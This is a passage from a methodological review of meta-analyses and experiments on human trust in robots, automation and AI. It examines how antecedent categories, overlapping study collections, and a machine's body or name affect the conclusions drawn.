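Few of these changes reverse an earlier finding. The result for expertise fills a gap in the data. Personality and comfort with robots might have been significant in 2011 too if the team had tested each factor separately.

The two new human factors are harder to interpret. Performance expectancy, the belief that using a machine will help one do something better, is close to trust in Lee and See's sense, which also concerns help in reaching a goal. People who fill in a questionnaire on both are answering nearly the same question twice, so a strong correlation between their answers would be poor evidence that one causes the other.

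Satisfaction has a different problem, because people can only be satisfied with an interaction after it has happened. A robot that works well will probably make people both more satisfied and more trusting. Satisfaction could then predict trust even if it had no effect on trust, and the effect of the robot's performance would appear in the averages as the effect of a human factor.

Even so, the newer results weaken the contrast between robots and automation. *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation* likewise reports that some human factors were significant for robots in the later analysis, although robot factors still had more impact. People's characteristics therefore seem to affect trust in both kinds of machine, but a list of significant factors doesn't show whether they matter equally for both.

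(More precise figures are in circulation. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, attributes a full set of pooled correlations to the 2021 article and uses them to check a simulation, but gives two incompatible totals for the studies and participants behind them. Anyone who wants to use those correlations should check them against the original first.)

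### What an updated average can show

A sequential meta-analysis updates an earlier one and compares the results. The updated average usually includes the old studies, so it understates how much the new ones differ from them. If both averages weight studies by their number of participants (N), a reader can work out the average for the added studies alone:

r_added = (N_total × r_total − N_old × r_old) / (N_total − N_old)

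Here is an example with invented figures. An early analysis finds an average correlation of .20 across 1,000 participants. An update brings the total to 4,000 participants and the average to .35. The added studies then average

(4,000 × .35 − 1,000 × .20) / 3,000 = .40

The published average rose by .15, but it still includes the old studies, which supplied a quarter of the participants. The new studies alone average .20 higher than the old ones. If the old studies had supplied half of the participants, the same rise would have meant a difference of .30.

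The formula assumes that the update keeps all the old studies with the same effect sizes and weights, which is often untrue. Switching to equal weights alone raises the 2011 average for robot factors from .24 to .37, so an update could show a large increase without any new studies. If the added studies supply only a tenth of the participants, a rounding error of .005 in the updated average also becomes an error of .05 in the formula's result.

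If the added studies really do have a different average, this may be because robots have changed, or because users have, for instance if more of them have met a robot before. Researchers may also have started to run different kinds of study. The 2011 team worked for the Army, whereas Hancock, Kessler and colleagues also cite work on home healthcare robots, on a humanoid robot's gaze, and on whether people follow health instructions better from a robot than from a tablet.

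A change in the mix of studies can move an average even if the correlation in each setting stays the same. For example, reliability might correlate with trust at .40 in laboratory teamwork and at .20 in surveys about home robots. If laboratory studies fell from 80% of the evidence to 40%, the pooled correlation would drop from .36 to .28. A reader might wrongly conclude that people had come to care less about reliability, when only the mix of settings had changed. Comparing old and new studies of the same kind would avoid this mistake. Analysts can also test publication year as a moderator, as researchers have since done for AI, but year is confounded with everything else that changed over the period.

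An antecedent can also become significant just because there are more data. A correlation of .10 in a sample of 200 people has a 95% confidence interval from −.04 to .24, which includes zero. In a sample of 1,000, the interval runs from .04 to .16, so the same correlation is significant. The 2011 correlation for human factors was close to the threshold for significance, and a modest amount of new data with the same average could have made it clearly significant. The change by 2021 is therefore not evidence that human factors had begun to matter more.

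### A separate decade of experiments

McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues avoided the overlap in the simplest way, by pooling only new studies, in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024). They covered research published between January 2011 and mid-2020 and presented the work as a follow-up to the 2011 analysis. They shortlisted 85 articles, but most didn't report the numbers needed to calculate an effect size or didn't meet the other criteria, which left 21 studies with 36 effects.

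The average effect was g = 0.36, about half of the 0.71 that the 2011 team found in experiments. Four of the 36 effects were extreme, two strongly positive and two strongly negative. Without them, the average was 0.33 and heterogeneity (I²) fell from 70% to 32%. McKenna and colleagues base their main conclusions on this smaller set, though they acknowledge that removing outliers is controversial.

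The evidence that the effects shrank, apparently by half, depends on whether the four extreme effects are included. The 2011 interval that allows for differences between studies runs from 0.41 to 1.01. Combining its uncertainty with that of the newer average gives an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.73 around the gap of 0.35, which includes zero. Without the four extreme effects, the gap is 0.38 and the interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.71, which excludes zero.

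The two collections also cover different comparisons. Some of the 2011 effects compare a robot in the room with a remote one, while the newer set includes investment games and agents that are not physical robots. The sign of an effect also depends on which condition is treated as the control. In one study, a robot either looked away from people or kept its gaze on them during a game. McKenna and colleagues treated looking away as the control, which gave an effect of −0.55. The opposite choice would have raised the average instead of lowering it.

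They then sorted the studies by what made the participant vulnerable:

| Source of vulnerability | Average g | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on a robot whose competence is uncertain | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Giving the robot personal information | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Risking money in an economic game | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Being near a large, heavy robot | 0.13 | 0.29 |

Only the average for relying on an uncertain robot differs significantly from zero. McKenna and colleagues conclude that designers who want to build trust should focus on the robot's performance, which seems to confirm the 2011 ranking.

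This is weak evidence, because the studies in that group mostly varied something other than performance. Their 13 effects come from changing, among other things, a robot's voice, gaze or dialogue, or from replacing a tablet with a robot. None compares a robot that often fails with one that rarely does. The closest comparison is between an algorithm that learns and one that doesn't, and the team removed its effect (g = 3.03) along with three others. In the 2011 scheme, voice and gaze would probably count as attributes, and dialogue as communication, which belongs to the environment. If anything, these experiments support the larger role for attributes that Zafrani reports from the 2021 analysis.

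### Children and two kinds of trust

*A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* (Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2021) checked whether the findings on adults also apply to children. It pooled 20 studies in which participants aged 3 to 17 met a physical robot designed to behave socially.

They separated two attitudes that most of the adult research combines. Competency trust is the belief that the robot is capable or reliable. An experimenter might measure it by having a robot and another informant give different names for an unfamiliar object, then asking the child which name is right. Social trust is the belief that the robot will keep its word. Researchers measure it by asking whether a child would tell the robot a secret, or by recording how much the child reveals.

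Stower and colleagues argue that social trust typically plays no role with devices such as autonomous cars. If so, social trust is a difference between social robots and conventional automation. A factor that leads a child to confide in a robot may have no counterpart in research on alarms, however carefully analysts match the studies.

The pooled results leave it unclear what causes either kind of trust. The team compared more human-like conditions with more robot-like ones, so a positive effect means more trust in the human-like version. For social trust, the average effect was d = 0.18, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.38. For competency trust, it was 0.17 when they analyzed it alone but −0.26 when they analyzed both kinds of trust together, and only the negative result was significant. Because the direction of the competency effect depends on the statistical model, it gives designers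 little guidance.

Part of the problem is that the "human-like" category combined a robot's expressive behavior, its physical form, comparisons with an actual human, and errors, which were included because earlier research had found that people see robots that make mistakes as more human. In the analysis of competency trust alone, children had more confidence in robots that made errors (d = 1.80). This result contradicts research on adults and is based on only three effects.

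The studies were also very small. Stower and colleagues calculate that a typical study had about an 11% chance of detecting an average-sized effect. For social trust, a study comparing two groups would need 491 children in each to have an 80% chance of detecting one.

### Were the three categories validated?

Hancock, Kessler and colleagues conclude that their results validate the division of antecedents into human, robot and context. Significant effects in every category show that each contains something that matters for trust, which is especially useful to know about the human category, but they don't show that this is the right way to sort the antecedents.

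Finding significant antecedents in every category does not validate the categories as a theory of trust, because sorting the antecedents alphabetically would pass the same test. Of the significant factors in Zafrani's account, attributes, comfort, culture and expertise fall between A and H, performance, personality and performance expectancy fall between I and P, and satisfaction falls between Q and Z.

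The scheme is also very hard to refute. Anything that affects a person's trust in a robot must belong to the person, the robot or the rest of the situation, so any finding would fit one of the three categories. The categories are convenient for organizing results, but the fact that the results fit them is little evidence for the scheme.

A more demanding test would examine whether the categories explain why some effects are larger than others, and do so better than a rival scheme such as Hoff and Bashir's division into dispositional, situational and learned trust. It would also check whether independent coders assign each factor to the same category. They would probably disagree about culture, which the 2011 team counted as part of the environment and Zafrani lists beside the user's personality.

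McKenna and colleagues ran the first part of such a test on their own four categories and found no significant difference between them (p = .53). The highest and lowest averages differ by 0.36, with a standard error of about 0.32, so the gap could easily be due to chance. They still singled out reliance on an uncertain robot because its average was the only one that differed from zero. But a category can have an effect without differing from the others, and the claim that the human, robot and context categories are valid involves much the same confusion.

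Neither of the other teams could have tested those three categories. Stower and colleagues collected 52 measures, of which 36 concern the robot, nine the child and seven the context. They analyzed only the robot measures, partly because there were too few of the others and partly because earlier meta-analyses had ranked robot factors as the most important. McKenna and colleagues also set aside variables such as task complexity to compare robot behaviors. The 2011 ranking has thus influenced which evidence later researchers pool, and a new analysis that finds mostly robot effects may partly reflect that choice.

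The categories have been applied to other machines in the same way. In *Trust in AI*, a talk at a US National Academies workshop, Hancock (2021) presented a model of trust in AI that again used the human, the machine and the context as its categories. Hancock explained that these came from the earlier model and only the factors within them came from the literature on AI.

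## 2020 to 2021: AI becomes a separate object of trust

In 2011, Hancock and colleagues wrote that people who get angry at a faulty machine know, at heart, that they are dealing with a distant human designer's work. They expected this to change soon, as machines became advanced enough for people to rightly see intentions in them. Within ten years, researchers were asking whether people trust AI for different reasons than they trust earlier technology.

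Ella Glikson and Anita Williams Woolley, who study organizations, argued that AI is a special case. Their review *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) covers about twenty years of empirical research from several disciplines. They describe AI as a new generation of technologies that interact with their surroundings and aim to simulate human intelligence. A system that learns may respond differently to the same request next month, and even its developers may be unable to explain a particular answer. A year of using such a system is therefore a less certain guide to what it will do than a year of living with a smoke alarm.

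In the 2021 talk on trust in AI, Hancock argued that there is not necessarily a threshold between two forms of technology, apparently meaning automated systems and autonomous systems that follow their own rules. If the change is gradual, sorting studies into "automation" and "AI" divides a continuous scale, and the average for each group depends on where the analyst divides it. Analysts could avoid this problem by rating each system on how much it learns and checking whether the causes of trust change along that scale.

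### Three forms of AI and two kinds of trust

Glikson and Woolley divide AI into three types by how it appears to users. Robotic AI has a physical body. Virtual AI has no body but has a distinct identity, such as a chatbot with a name or an animated character on a screen. Embedded AI, such as the software that ranks search results, has neither, and people may not notice that they are using it.

They also distinguish cognitive trust, which is based on judging how well the system works, from emotional trust, which is based on feelings such as liking or security. An older person may be certain that a care robot will never skip a pill and still feel uneasy alone with it.

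Glikson and Woolley tie cognitive trust to four features of the system: its reliability, its transparency (how far people can see how it works), its tangibility (whether people can see or touch it), and its immediacy behaviors (actions that create a sense of closeness, such as responding promptly or turning toward the speaker). They tie emotional trust especially to anthropomorphism, or human likeness.

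This distinction could explain why human likeness seems to matter more in some collections of studies than in others. Suppose human likeness correlates with emotional trust at .40 and with cognitive trust at .10, whatever the machine. If 80% of robot studies but only 20% of software studies measured emotional trust, the average correlation would be .34 for robots and .16 for software. Human likeness would then look about twice as important for robots, only because robot studies measured emotional trust more often.

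Glikson and Woolley also predict that the same factor affects trust differently depending on the form of AI. For instance, low reliability should harm trust more in embedded AI than in robots. This is plausible because users can judge embedded AI by little except its results, whereas a robot's movements, voice and appearance also shape their opinion. Predicting this interaction is more specific than claiming that people trust robots more than software.

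They also found that trust in robots tended to start low and grow with direct experience, while trust in virtual and embedded AI often started high and fell as people ran into errors. Suppose that over a month, average trust in a robot rises from 40 to 60 while trust in a program falls from 70 to 50. The program leads by 30 points on the first day, but the robot leads by 10 at the end of the month. Most robot experiments would miss this reversal because they measure trust once, after a short encounter.

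These predictions are reasonable but not well tested. Glikson and Woolley mostly had to compare studies of robots with separate studies of software, so what looks like an effect of form may come from how researchers study each one. Imagine that software researchers tell participants the program's error rate, while robot researchers let participants discover it over a few tasks. Reliability would then appear to matter more for software, because only the software users know how reliable their system is. Glikson and Woolley themselves note that researchers measure trust in many different ways and rely heavily on short experiments with small samples. (Yu later tested the effect of form within a single set of AI studies.)

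### Sixty-five articles on trust in AI

Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2021) pooled the evidence statistically in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that earlier meta-analyses had covered robots, automation and technology in general, but that none had looked specifically at the antecedents of trust in AI. (The article went online in 2021 but appeared in a journal issue in 2023, so some researchers cite it by the later year.)

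The team used 65 articles and again sorted the antecedents into three categories, which they call the human, the AI and the shared context. They divided human factors into characteristics and abilities, and AI factors into performance and attributes. The only subcategory of context that they name in their abstract is the task. Hancock, one of the four authors, set out the rules for including a study in the 2021 talk:

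- The article had to come from a peer-reviewed journal or the proceedings of a conference.
- At least one analysis had to treat trust in AI as the outcome.
- The article had to give enough statistics to calculate an effect size.
- The participants could not come from a vulnerable group, such as patients or people under 18.
- The article had to be in English or have an English translation.
- Each set of data could count only once, even if it appeared in several publications.

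The peer-review rule makes the results harder to compare with those for robots, because the 2011 team also accepted dissertations and technical reports. Without Ross's dissertation, the correlation for the robot's attributes would be higher than the published correlations for human and environmental factors instead of lower than both, and only one experiment on robot performance, a study of movement speed, would remain. A reader who missed the change of rule could mistake its effects for a difference between robots and AI.

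Leaving out unpublished work may also inflate averages, since studies that find no effect are harder to publish. Suppose 20 teams study a factor and their correlations with trust average .10. If journals accept only the ten studies with the largest correlations, and these average .20, a meta-analysis of journal articles will report twice the correct figure.

Because vulnerable groups were excluded, the results don't cover patients or schoolchildren, although hospitals and schools are among the places where trust in AI matters most.

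### What predicted trust in AI

Kaplan and colleagues report in their abstract that every category they examined significantly predicted trust in AI. So did many individual antecedents, including the AI's reliability and anthropomorphism. The abstract contains no effect sizes, so it doesn't show which predictors are strongest.

Testing many antecedents also tends to produce a few false positives. If 30 factors had no effect and a team tested each separately at the usual 5% level, one or two would appear significant on average, and the chance of at least one would be 79%. Reliability is unlikely to be a false positive, because Ross's experiments had already found that people trust more reliable aids more. Findings about factors that only one or two studies of AI have examined are more doubtful.

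In the talk, Hancock said that reliability remains critical to trust in AI, but asked how researchers can establish objective levels of reliability. They can measure a smoke alarm's reliability by counting missed fires and false alarms. But advice about which job to take often has no agreed right answer, so researchers may have to rely on users' ratings, which are weaker evidence of what causes trust.

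The result for anthropomorphism is harder to interpret because the word could again mean either a human-like design or a person's tendency to see human qualities in things. Designers can change only the first, for example by giving an assistant a human voice.

Kaplan and colleagues point out that some factors that influence trust are unrelated to how well the AI performs. They suggest that designers could use the findings to raise or lower trust as required. Hancock warned in the talk that the model could help to increase trust even in malevolent systems. Designers could also cause harm unintentionally. If a friendly manner makes people trust a medical chatbot more without making it more accurate, some of them will follow wrong advice that they would otherwise have checked.

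### Chatbots, robots, vehicles and plain algorithms

Kaplan and colleagues also examined whether the use of the AI is a moderator. They distinguished four uses, which overlap with Glikson and Woolley's three forms but don't match them exactly:

| Use of AI | Closest form | Physical body |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Virtual | No |
| Robots | Robotic | Yes |
| Automated vehicles | Robotic or embedded | Yes |
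| Plain algorithms | Embedded | No |

Automated vehicles are difficult to classify. A self-driving car is a robot in the broad sense because it senses the road and moves through it. But its passengers may think of it as an ordinary car with clever software, in which case the AI is embedded. Research on self-driving cars could therefore be counted as evidence about either robots or software when the two are compared.

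The abstract lists the four uses as possible moderators but gives no result for them. The meaning of any result would depend on whether the team averaged all the antecedents for each use and compared the averages, or tested one antecedent at a time. Suppose that for chatbots, reliability correlates with trust at .50 and human likeness at .10, and that the figures are reversed for robots. Both averages are .30, so comparing them would show no difference, although people trust chatbots and robots for almost opposite reasons. Analysts need to test each antecedent separately to find out whether the causes of trust differ.

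That takes many studies, because the five subcategories, four uses and two kinds of data (correlations and group differences) make 40 combinations. If each of the 65 articles contributed to one combination, the average would be fewer than two articles per combination. If each contributed to three, the average would still be only about five, and some combinations would have none because the articles would be concentrated in the popular ones. Hancock said in the talk that rigorous research on trust in AI was "threadbare", and that work on context and on teams of people and AI was perhaps the scarcest.

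The chatbots in these studies also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. Many earlier chatbots followed scripts or handled a narrow set of requests, so the results may not apply to systems that can discuss almost any topic.

### The rankings side by side

The table below compares the four meta-analyses. It lists each category's rank and average effect, with the number of studies in parentheses. A dash means there is no confirmed figure.

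| | Robots 2011: correlations (r) | Robots 2011: experiments (d) | Automation 2016: correlations (r) | Automation 2016: experiments (g) | Robots 2021 | AI 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1st: .24 (8) | 1st: .67 (8) | 1st: .41 (–) | 1st: .53 (–) | some factors significant (–) | significant (–) |
| Environment or context | 2nd: .11 (4) | 2nd: .47 (5) | too few to pool | too few to pool | some factors significant (–) | significant (–) |
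| Human | 3rd: .09 (7) | 3rd: −.02 (2) | 2nd: .16 (–) | 2nd: .49 (–) | some factors significant (–) | significant (–) |
| Machine: performance | .34 (5) | .71 (2) | – | – | – | reliability significant (–) |
| Machine: attributes | .03 (5) | .47 (8) | – | – | – | anthropomorphism significant (–) |
| All factors | .26 (10) | .71 (11) | .34 (16) | .48 (30) | – | – (65 articles) |

(The robot column for 2021 leaves out the correlations that Kalluri attributes to that article, because the totals given for the studies behind them conflict.)

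The most consistent result is that machine factors rank first for robots and conventional automation, in both correlations and experiments. For AI, reliability was significant, which fits this pattern but doesn't establish a ranking, because human and contextual factors were significant too.

Human factors rank last in all four ranked columns. They place second for automation and third for robots only because Schaefer, Chen and colleagues had too few environmental effects to pool, which left two categories to rank for automation. In the automation experiments, human factors (.49) are nearly level with machine factors (.53). The gap is much larger in the robot experiments, but only because of the unreliable estimate of −.02 for human factors.

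Attributes also seem to matter more for AI. They had almost no correlation with trust in robots, whereas anthropomorphism had a significant effect on trust in AI. The robot figure is again the weaker one because it depends so heavily on Ross's dissertation, so people may have cared about human likeness in robots all along.

The change in the environment's effect on trust is the least clear, because the category seems to cover different factors for robots and AI. For robots in 2011, it included very little about the task. The AI paper's abstract mentions only the task under context, and Hancock named teamwork between people and AI as one of the least studied topics. The robot results may therefore mostly show how trust varies with culture and communication, while the AI results show how it varies with the job the system does. If the two averages differed, the type of machine would be only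 one of several possible reasons.

### Why the columns are not independent

Four separate teams who agreed that machine factors come first would be strong evidence. If the order were pure luck, the chance of machine factors coming first would be one in three in each robot column, which ranks three categories, and one in two in each automation column, which ranks two. The chance of this happening in all four would be

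1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/36, or about 3%

This calculation is only valid if the columns are independent, and they aren't. The two robot columns share some studies, and the automation collection may include robot studies too. If the columns overlapped so much that the same type of factor always came first in all of them, the chance of that being machine factors could be as high as 33%. The true figure is between 3% and 33%, and calculating it would require knowing how much the collections overlap.

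Hancock worked on all of the analyses, and all four people who wrote the AI article also helped write *Evolving Trust in Robots*, the 2021 robot analysis. The same US Department of Energy contract supported both papers. Experience with earlier projects probably made the later ones more consistent and so easier to compare, but a questionable decision can also carry over from one paper to the next. For example, if the AI team classed a system's ability to learn as an attribute, as the 2011 team did with a robot's adaptability, the agreement between the two papers would not be evidence that the classification is right.

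The AI column also includes robots, since they are one of the four uses that Kaplan and colleagues examined. This makes robots and AI look more alike than they may be. If robots supply a share s of the evidence on AI, and a factor has the same average effect on trust in robots in both collections, then

gap between the AI and robot columns = (1 − s) × gap between other AI and robots

Suppose reliability correlates with trust at .30 for robots and .50 for all other AI, a gap of .20. If robots supply a quarter of the evidence on AI, the robot and AI columns will differ by only .15. If automated vehicles supply another quarter and behave like robots, the difference falls to .10, half the real gap.

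Hancock said in the talk that all the data from the AI analysis are open to inspection. So other researchers could remove the data on robots and vehicles, compare the rest with the robot studies, and check how much of the similarity between the columns comes from the overlap.

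## 2007 to 2026: experiments that change only the machine's body or name

In some experiments, everyone does the same task and only the machine differs, which avoids the problem of overlapping collections of studies. Some researchers change the machine's body, for instance by replacing a robot with an animated copy on a screen. Others keep the system the same and change only its name.

Most of these experiments can only show whether people trust one machine more than another. A few also vary a possible cause of trust, such as how often the machine is wrong, and these can show whether that cause affects trust differently depending on the machine's body or name.

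### The same conversation with a different body

In *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot* (Powers, Kiesler and colleagues, 2007), 113 people talked about their health habits with a machine for 10 to 15 minutes. The machine asked its questions aloud and participants typed their answers. Some met a nursing robot in the same room, and some saw that robot life-size on a screen while it stood in another room. The rest talked to an animated copy of it.

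| | People | Rated trustworthiness | Words about their own bad behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animated copy on a monitor | 19 | 3.64 | 28.6 |
| Animated copy on a large screen | 19 | 3.89 | 22.6 |
| Robot in another room, on a large screen | 38 | 4.04 | 16.3 |
| Robot in the same room | 37 | 4.33 | 15.7 |

(*Evolving Trust in Robots* also cites a 2008 journal article by Kiesler and colleagues on a robot and a robot-like agent, which apparently describes the same experiment.)

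Powers and colleagues tested six personality ratings together. The robots scored higher than their animated copies, and the robot in the room scored higher than the remote robot shown on a screen. The result for trustworthiness alone is less clear. Based on the published standard errors, the robots scored about 0.42 higher than the copies (95% interval 0.03 to 0.81), and the robot in the room scored 0.29 higher than the remote one (95% interval −0.15 to 0.73). People therefore seem to trust a real robot more than an animated one, but it is uncertain whether sharing a room with the robot increases trust.

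The last column shows the opposite result. In their research on children, Stower and colleagues treat confiding in a robot as a sign of social trust, and by that measure people trusted the robots less than the copies. Powers and colleagues had predicted that people would reveal less to a robot, because they worry more about being judged when somebody is present. So which machine people appear to trust more can depend on how researchers measure trust.

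Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues (2008), in *The effect of presence on human-robot interaction*, measured people's behaviour rather than asking for ratings. Participants moved books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on video. They greeted and cooperated with it in both cases, but were more likely to follow an unusual instruction when the robot was in the room. This is weak evidence of trust, since people may also comply because refusing face to face is awkward.

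The robot also did better in *People respond better to robots than computer tablets delivering healthcare instructions* (Mann, MacDonald and colleagues, 2015). Either a robot or a tablet asked 65 people health questions and asked them to do simple physical tests and a relaxation exercise. People who had the robot rated it higher on trust, smiled and spoke more, and were more likely to do the relaxation exercise.

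The review *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019) found a similar pattern across a wider set of experiments. It classed 63% as purely favorable to a physical body and 6% as mostly or purely unfavorable, with the rest mixed or neutral. However, these figures cover task performance and impressions of every kind, not just trust, and they don't show how large the effects were.

Some experiments found no such advantage. According to the review *AI Apology* (2024), Natarajan and Gombolay compared four robot forms in 2020 and found no significant effect of form on trust. They suggested that participants may have been too far from the robots to respond to their bodies.

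It is also hard to change a machine's body and nothing else. In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), people used a language-model agent in the form of text, a voice or a robot. They ran into the most failures with the voice, fewer with the robot and the fewest with text. If the team had compared trust in the three versions, they could easily have mistaken an effect of reliability for an effect of the body.

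Comparisons between bodies can also affect the rankings in a meta-analysis. Hancock and colleagues counted a robot's proximity as one of its attributes in 2011, so a comparison between a robot in the room and one on a screen raised the average for attributes. Research on alarms has no equivalent comparison. Attributes could look more important for robots simply because robot researchers ask whether having a body matters.

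### The same system under a different name

Renaming a machine avoids the problem of uneven failure rates, because only one word of the description changes. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) reported two online experiments of this kind in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*.

In the first, 397 people each rated one of ten terms on scales from 1 to 5. Ratings were higher for "artificial intelligence" than for "automated system" on capability (4.01 against 3.71), human-likeness (2.39 against 1.82) and complexity (3.76 against 3.19). But the term made no significant difference when participants judged whether the machine or a human would do better at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or evaluating job interviews.

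In the second experiment, 622 people each read a short story about a decision made without human intervention and rated their trust in the decision from 1 to 7. Depending on the story, the decision-maker either assigned maintenance jobs in a factory or evaluated a call-center worker from recordings of calls. It was called either a manager or one of six kinds of machine.

| Name in the story | Evaluating a worker | Assigning maintenance | Difference |
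|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 4.61 | 5.38 | 0.77 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 | 0.93 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 | 1.67 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 | 2.09 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 | 2.10 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 | 2.46 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 | 2.62 |

The type of task belongs to the environment category in the 2011 scheme, so this experiment crosses the machine's name with an antecedent of trust. The last column gives the effect of the task under each name. The effect was much smaller, by about 1.5 points, for a "sophisticated statistical model" than for "artificial intelligence", and this gap is too large to put down to chance. The gap between "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence" was only just significant, and it was one of five such gaps that Langer and colleagues tested.

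Results were similar for "automated system", "robot" and "artificial intelligence", the three names closest to the classes of machine compared here. The effect of the task was about 0.35 points smaller for each of the first two names than for "artificial intelligence", and the interval around each difference runs from about −0.4 to 1.1. With around 45 people reading each version, the experiment could detect only differences of roughly 0.7 points or more.

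The level of trust differed in some cases. People trusted a "robot" to evaluate a worker significantly more than they trusted "artificial intelligence", though nothing in the story indicated that the robot had a body.

The choice of word can also decide whether a finding replicates. An earlier study by Min Kyung Lee (not the Lee of Lee and See) found no significant difference in trust between an algorithm and a manager for assigning work. Langer and colleagues got the same result when they called the machine a "robot" or a "computer program". With the other four terms, including Lee's own "algorithm", people trusted the machine significantly less than the manager. But the terms differed less from each other than this suggests. "Robot" scored only 0.28 higher than "automated system" on that task, which could easily be chance.

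This is a problem when comparing meta-analyses, because part of any difference between an average for automation and an average for AI could come from what the experimenters called the software.

A label may matter less when people use the system themselves. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a dilemma from their own lives with a chatbot that tended to flatter and agree with them. Adding a plain label that identified it as AI changed none of the measured perceptions significantly, with every effect below d = 0.08, though participants may have already known it was AI. Explicit warnings about the flattery or its effects did lower trust in the chatbot's performance, but only by d = 0.11. Those warnings describe how the system behaves rather than what kind of machine it is.

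*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) compared AI with people, but its design would also suit a comparison between machines. Participants read health texts written by a person or a language model, each labelled "human" or "AI" regardless of its true source. The language model's texts scored 0.25 points higher on trust than the human ones under the "human" label and 0.22 points higher under the "AI" label. The AI label lowered trust slightly, but the difference between the texts was practically the same under both labels (p = .71 for the interaction).

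### Empathy, warmth and apologies

Other experiments vary both a machine's appearance and how it communicates. In *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, 80 people rated medical chatbots with three degrees of human likeness, each with and without empathic replies. Empathy raised trust in all three, and its effect was larger for chatbots that looked more human. This is a small difference in the causes of trust. The interaction between empathy and appearance accounted for about 6% of the variation not explained by other effects (partial η² = .064), compared with 90% for appearance.

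That 90% is suspiciously high. Every participant saw all six versions and could probably guess what the researchers were comparing, so they may have rated the versions by how they thought a more human-like or caring chatbot should score.

The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* describes an experiment in which warmth produced more trust than competence in human-like chatbots but less in machine-like ones. If this holds up, a designer can't use one ranking of the two causes for every kind of chatbot. The result doesn't show that competence matters less in human-like chatbots, since the order would also reverse if only the effect of warmth changed. The review reports mixed results for human-like design overall. Several experiments found no effect on trust, or found one only under certain conditions.

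Pei and colleagues (2023) varied the machine's apology and its body independently. *AI Apology* reported more trust in a physical or virtual robot than in a map interface, but no direct difference between the two robots. These results compare overall levels of trust, so they don't show whether an apology works better when it comes from a robot.

### Does a human-like machine lose less trust when it is wrong?

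Reliability is the cause of trust with the best evidence, so it matters most whether its effect depends on the machine. Glikson and Woolley predicted that low reliability would reduce trust in embedded AI more than in robots.

de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Almost Human*, ran three experiments on a closely related question. Participants received advice from a computer, an avatar (an animated character) or a human, and the advice gradually got worse. Trust in the more human-like advisers held up better, especially when there was more uncertainty. De Visser and colleagues call this trust resilience.

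This is an interaction, because the same fall in reliability had a larger effect on trust in the computer. When the advisers also tried to repair trust in a human-like way, the differences between them largely disappeared. These repair attempts therefore probably helped the computer most, which would be a second difference in the causes of trust.

The finding fits Glikson and Woolley's prediction but doesn't test it directly. An avatar has a face but no physical body, so the experiments concern human likeness. The results may not apply to a warehouse robot, which has a body but doesn't look human.

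*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024) repeated the experiment with a robot among the advisers. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The advice was always right at first, then right 67.5% of the time, then 50%, and finally never. Trust again fell differently for different advisers, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient.

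The replication may have been too short to settle the question. If the words were divided evenly, each person received only six recommendations from each adviser at each level of reliability. Everyone also worked with all four advisers, so a bad experience with one may have made them warier of the next.

*Trust Me If You Can* (Mücksch, Papen and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite interaction. In an online experiment, participants used either a "digital human" (an AI-driven character that looks and acts much like a person) or an ordinary point-and-click interface. Without errors, participants trusted the digital human more than the interface, but errors reduced trust in the digital human more. Mücksch and colleagues suggest that building trust is a social process, and that the digital human failed at it.

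Differences in starting trust could explain both this result and de Visser's. Suppose errors bring trust in any machine down to about 40 out of 100. A machine that starts at 80 loses 40 points and one that starts at 60 loses 20, so the machine trusted more at the start loses more, whatever it looks like. In Mücksch's experiment, the digital human started higher. If de Visser's participants trusted the computer most at first, which would fit Glikson and Woolley's finding that trust in software often starts high, the computer had more trust to lose.

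Measuring the loss as a percentage can also remove an interaction. If errors reduce trust in a digital human from 80 to 40 and trust in a plain interface from 60 to 30, trust in the digital human falls by ten more points, but both fall by half. Researchers who want to show that a machine's form changes the effect of errors should therefore report trust before and after the errors, and ideally compare machines that people trusted equally at the start.

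*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* reports a fourth experiment, which presented the same automated aid as either a realistic humanoid robot or a robot's camera eye. It tested trust calibration, which means relying on a machine when it is right and not when it is wrong. The researchers predicted that the humanoid might seem more trustworthy but would not improve calibration, because its looks give no clue to when the aid is reliable. As the title indicates, better communication improved calibration but a human-like appearance didn't. People can therefore give a human-like machine higher ratings without using its advice any more accurately.

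Eight of these experiments cross a machine's form or name with another possible influence on trust, which in four of them is reliability. Glikson and Woolley's prediction remains plausible but unconfirmed. De Visser's results agree with it in direction, Mücksch's disagree with it, and the other two give it no clear support. Only Hapsari and colleagues compared a robot with a computer as reliability fell.

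Larger experiments would help, but they would need many participants. Suppose better advice raises trust by 0.75 standard deviations for a program and by 0.50 for a robot. A researcher needs about 126 people, half given good advice and half given bad, for an 80% chance of detecting the robot effect alone. Detecting the 0.25 difference between the two effects takes about 2,000 people if each person uses only one version. Yu's collection of 120 studies has far more data than any one of these experiments, but comparisons within it are only observational.

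## 2025: one body of AI studies divided by embodiment

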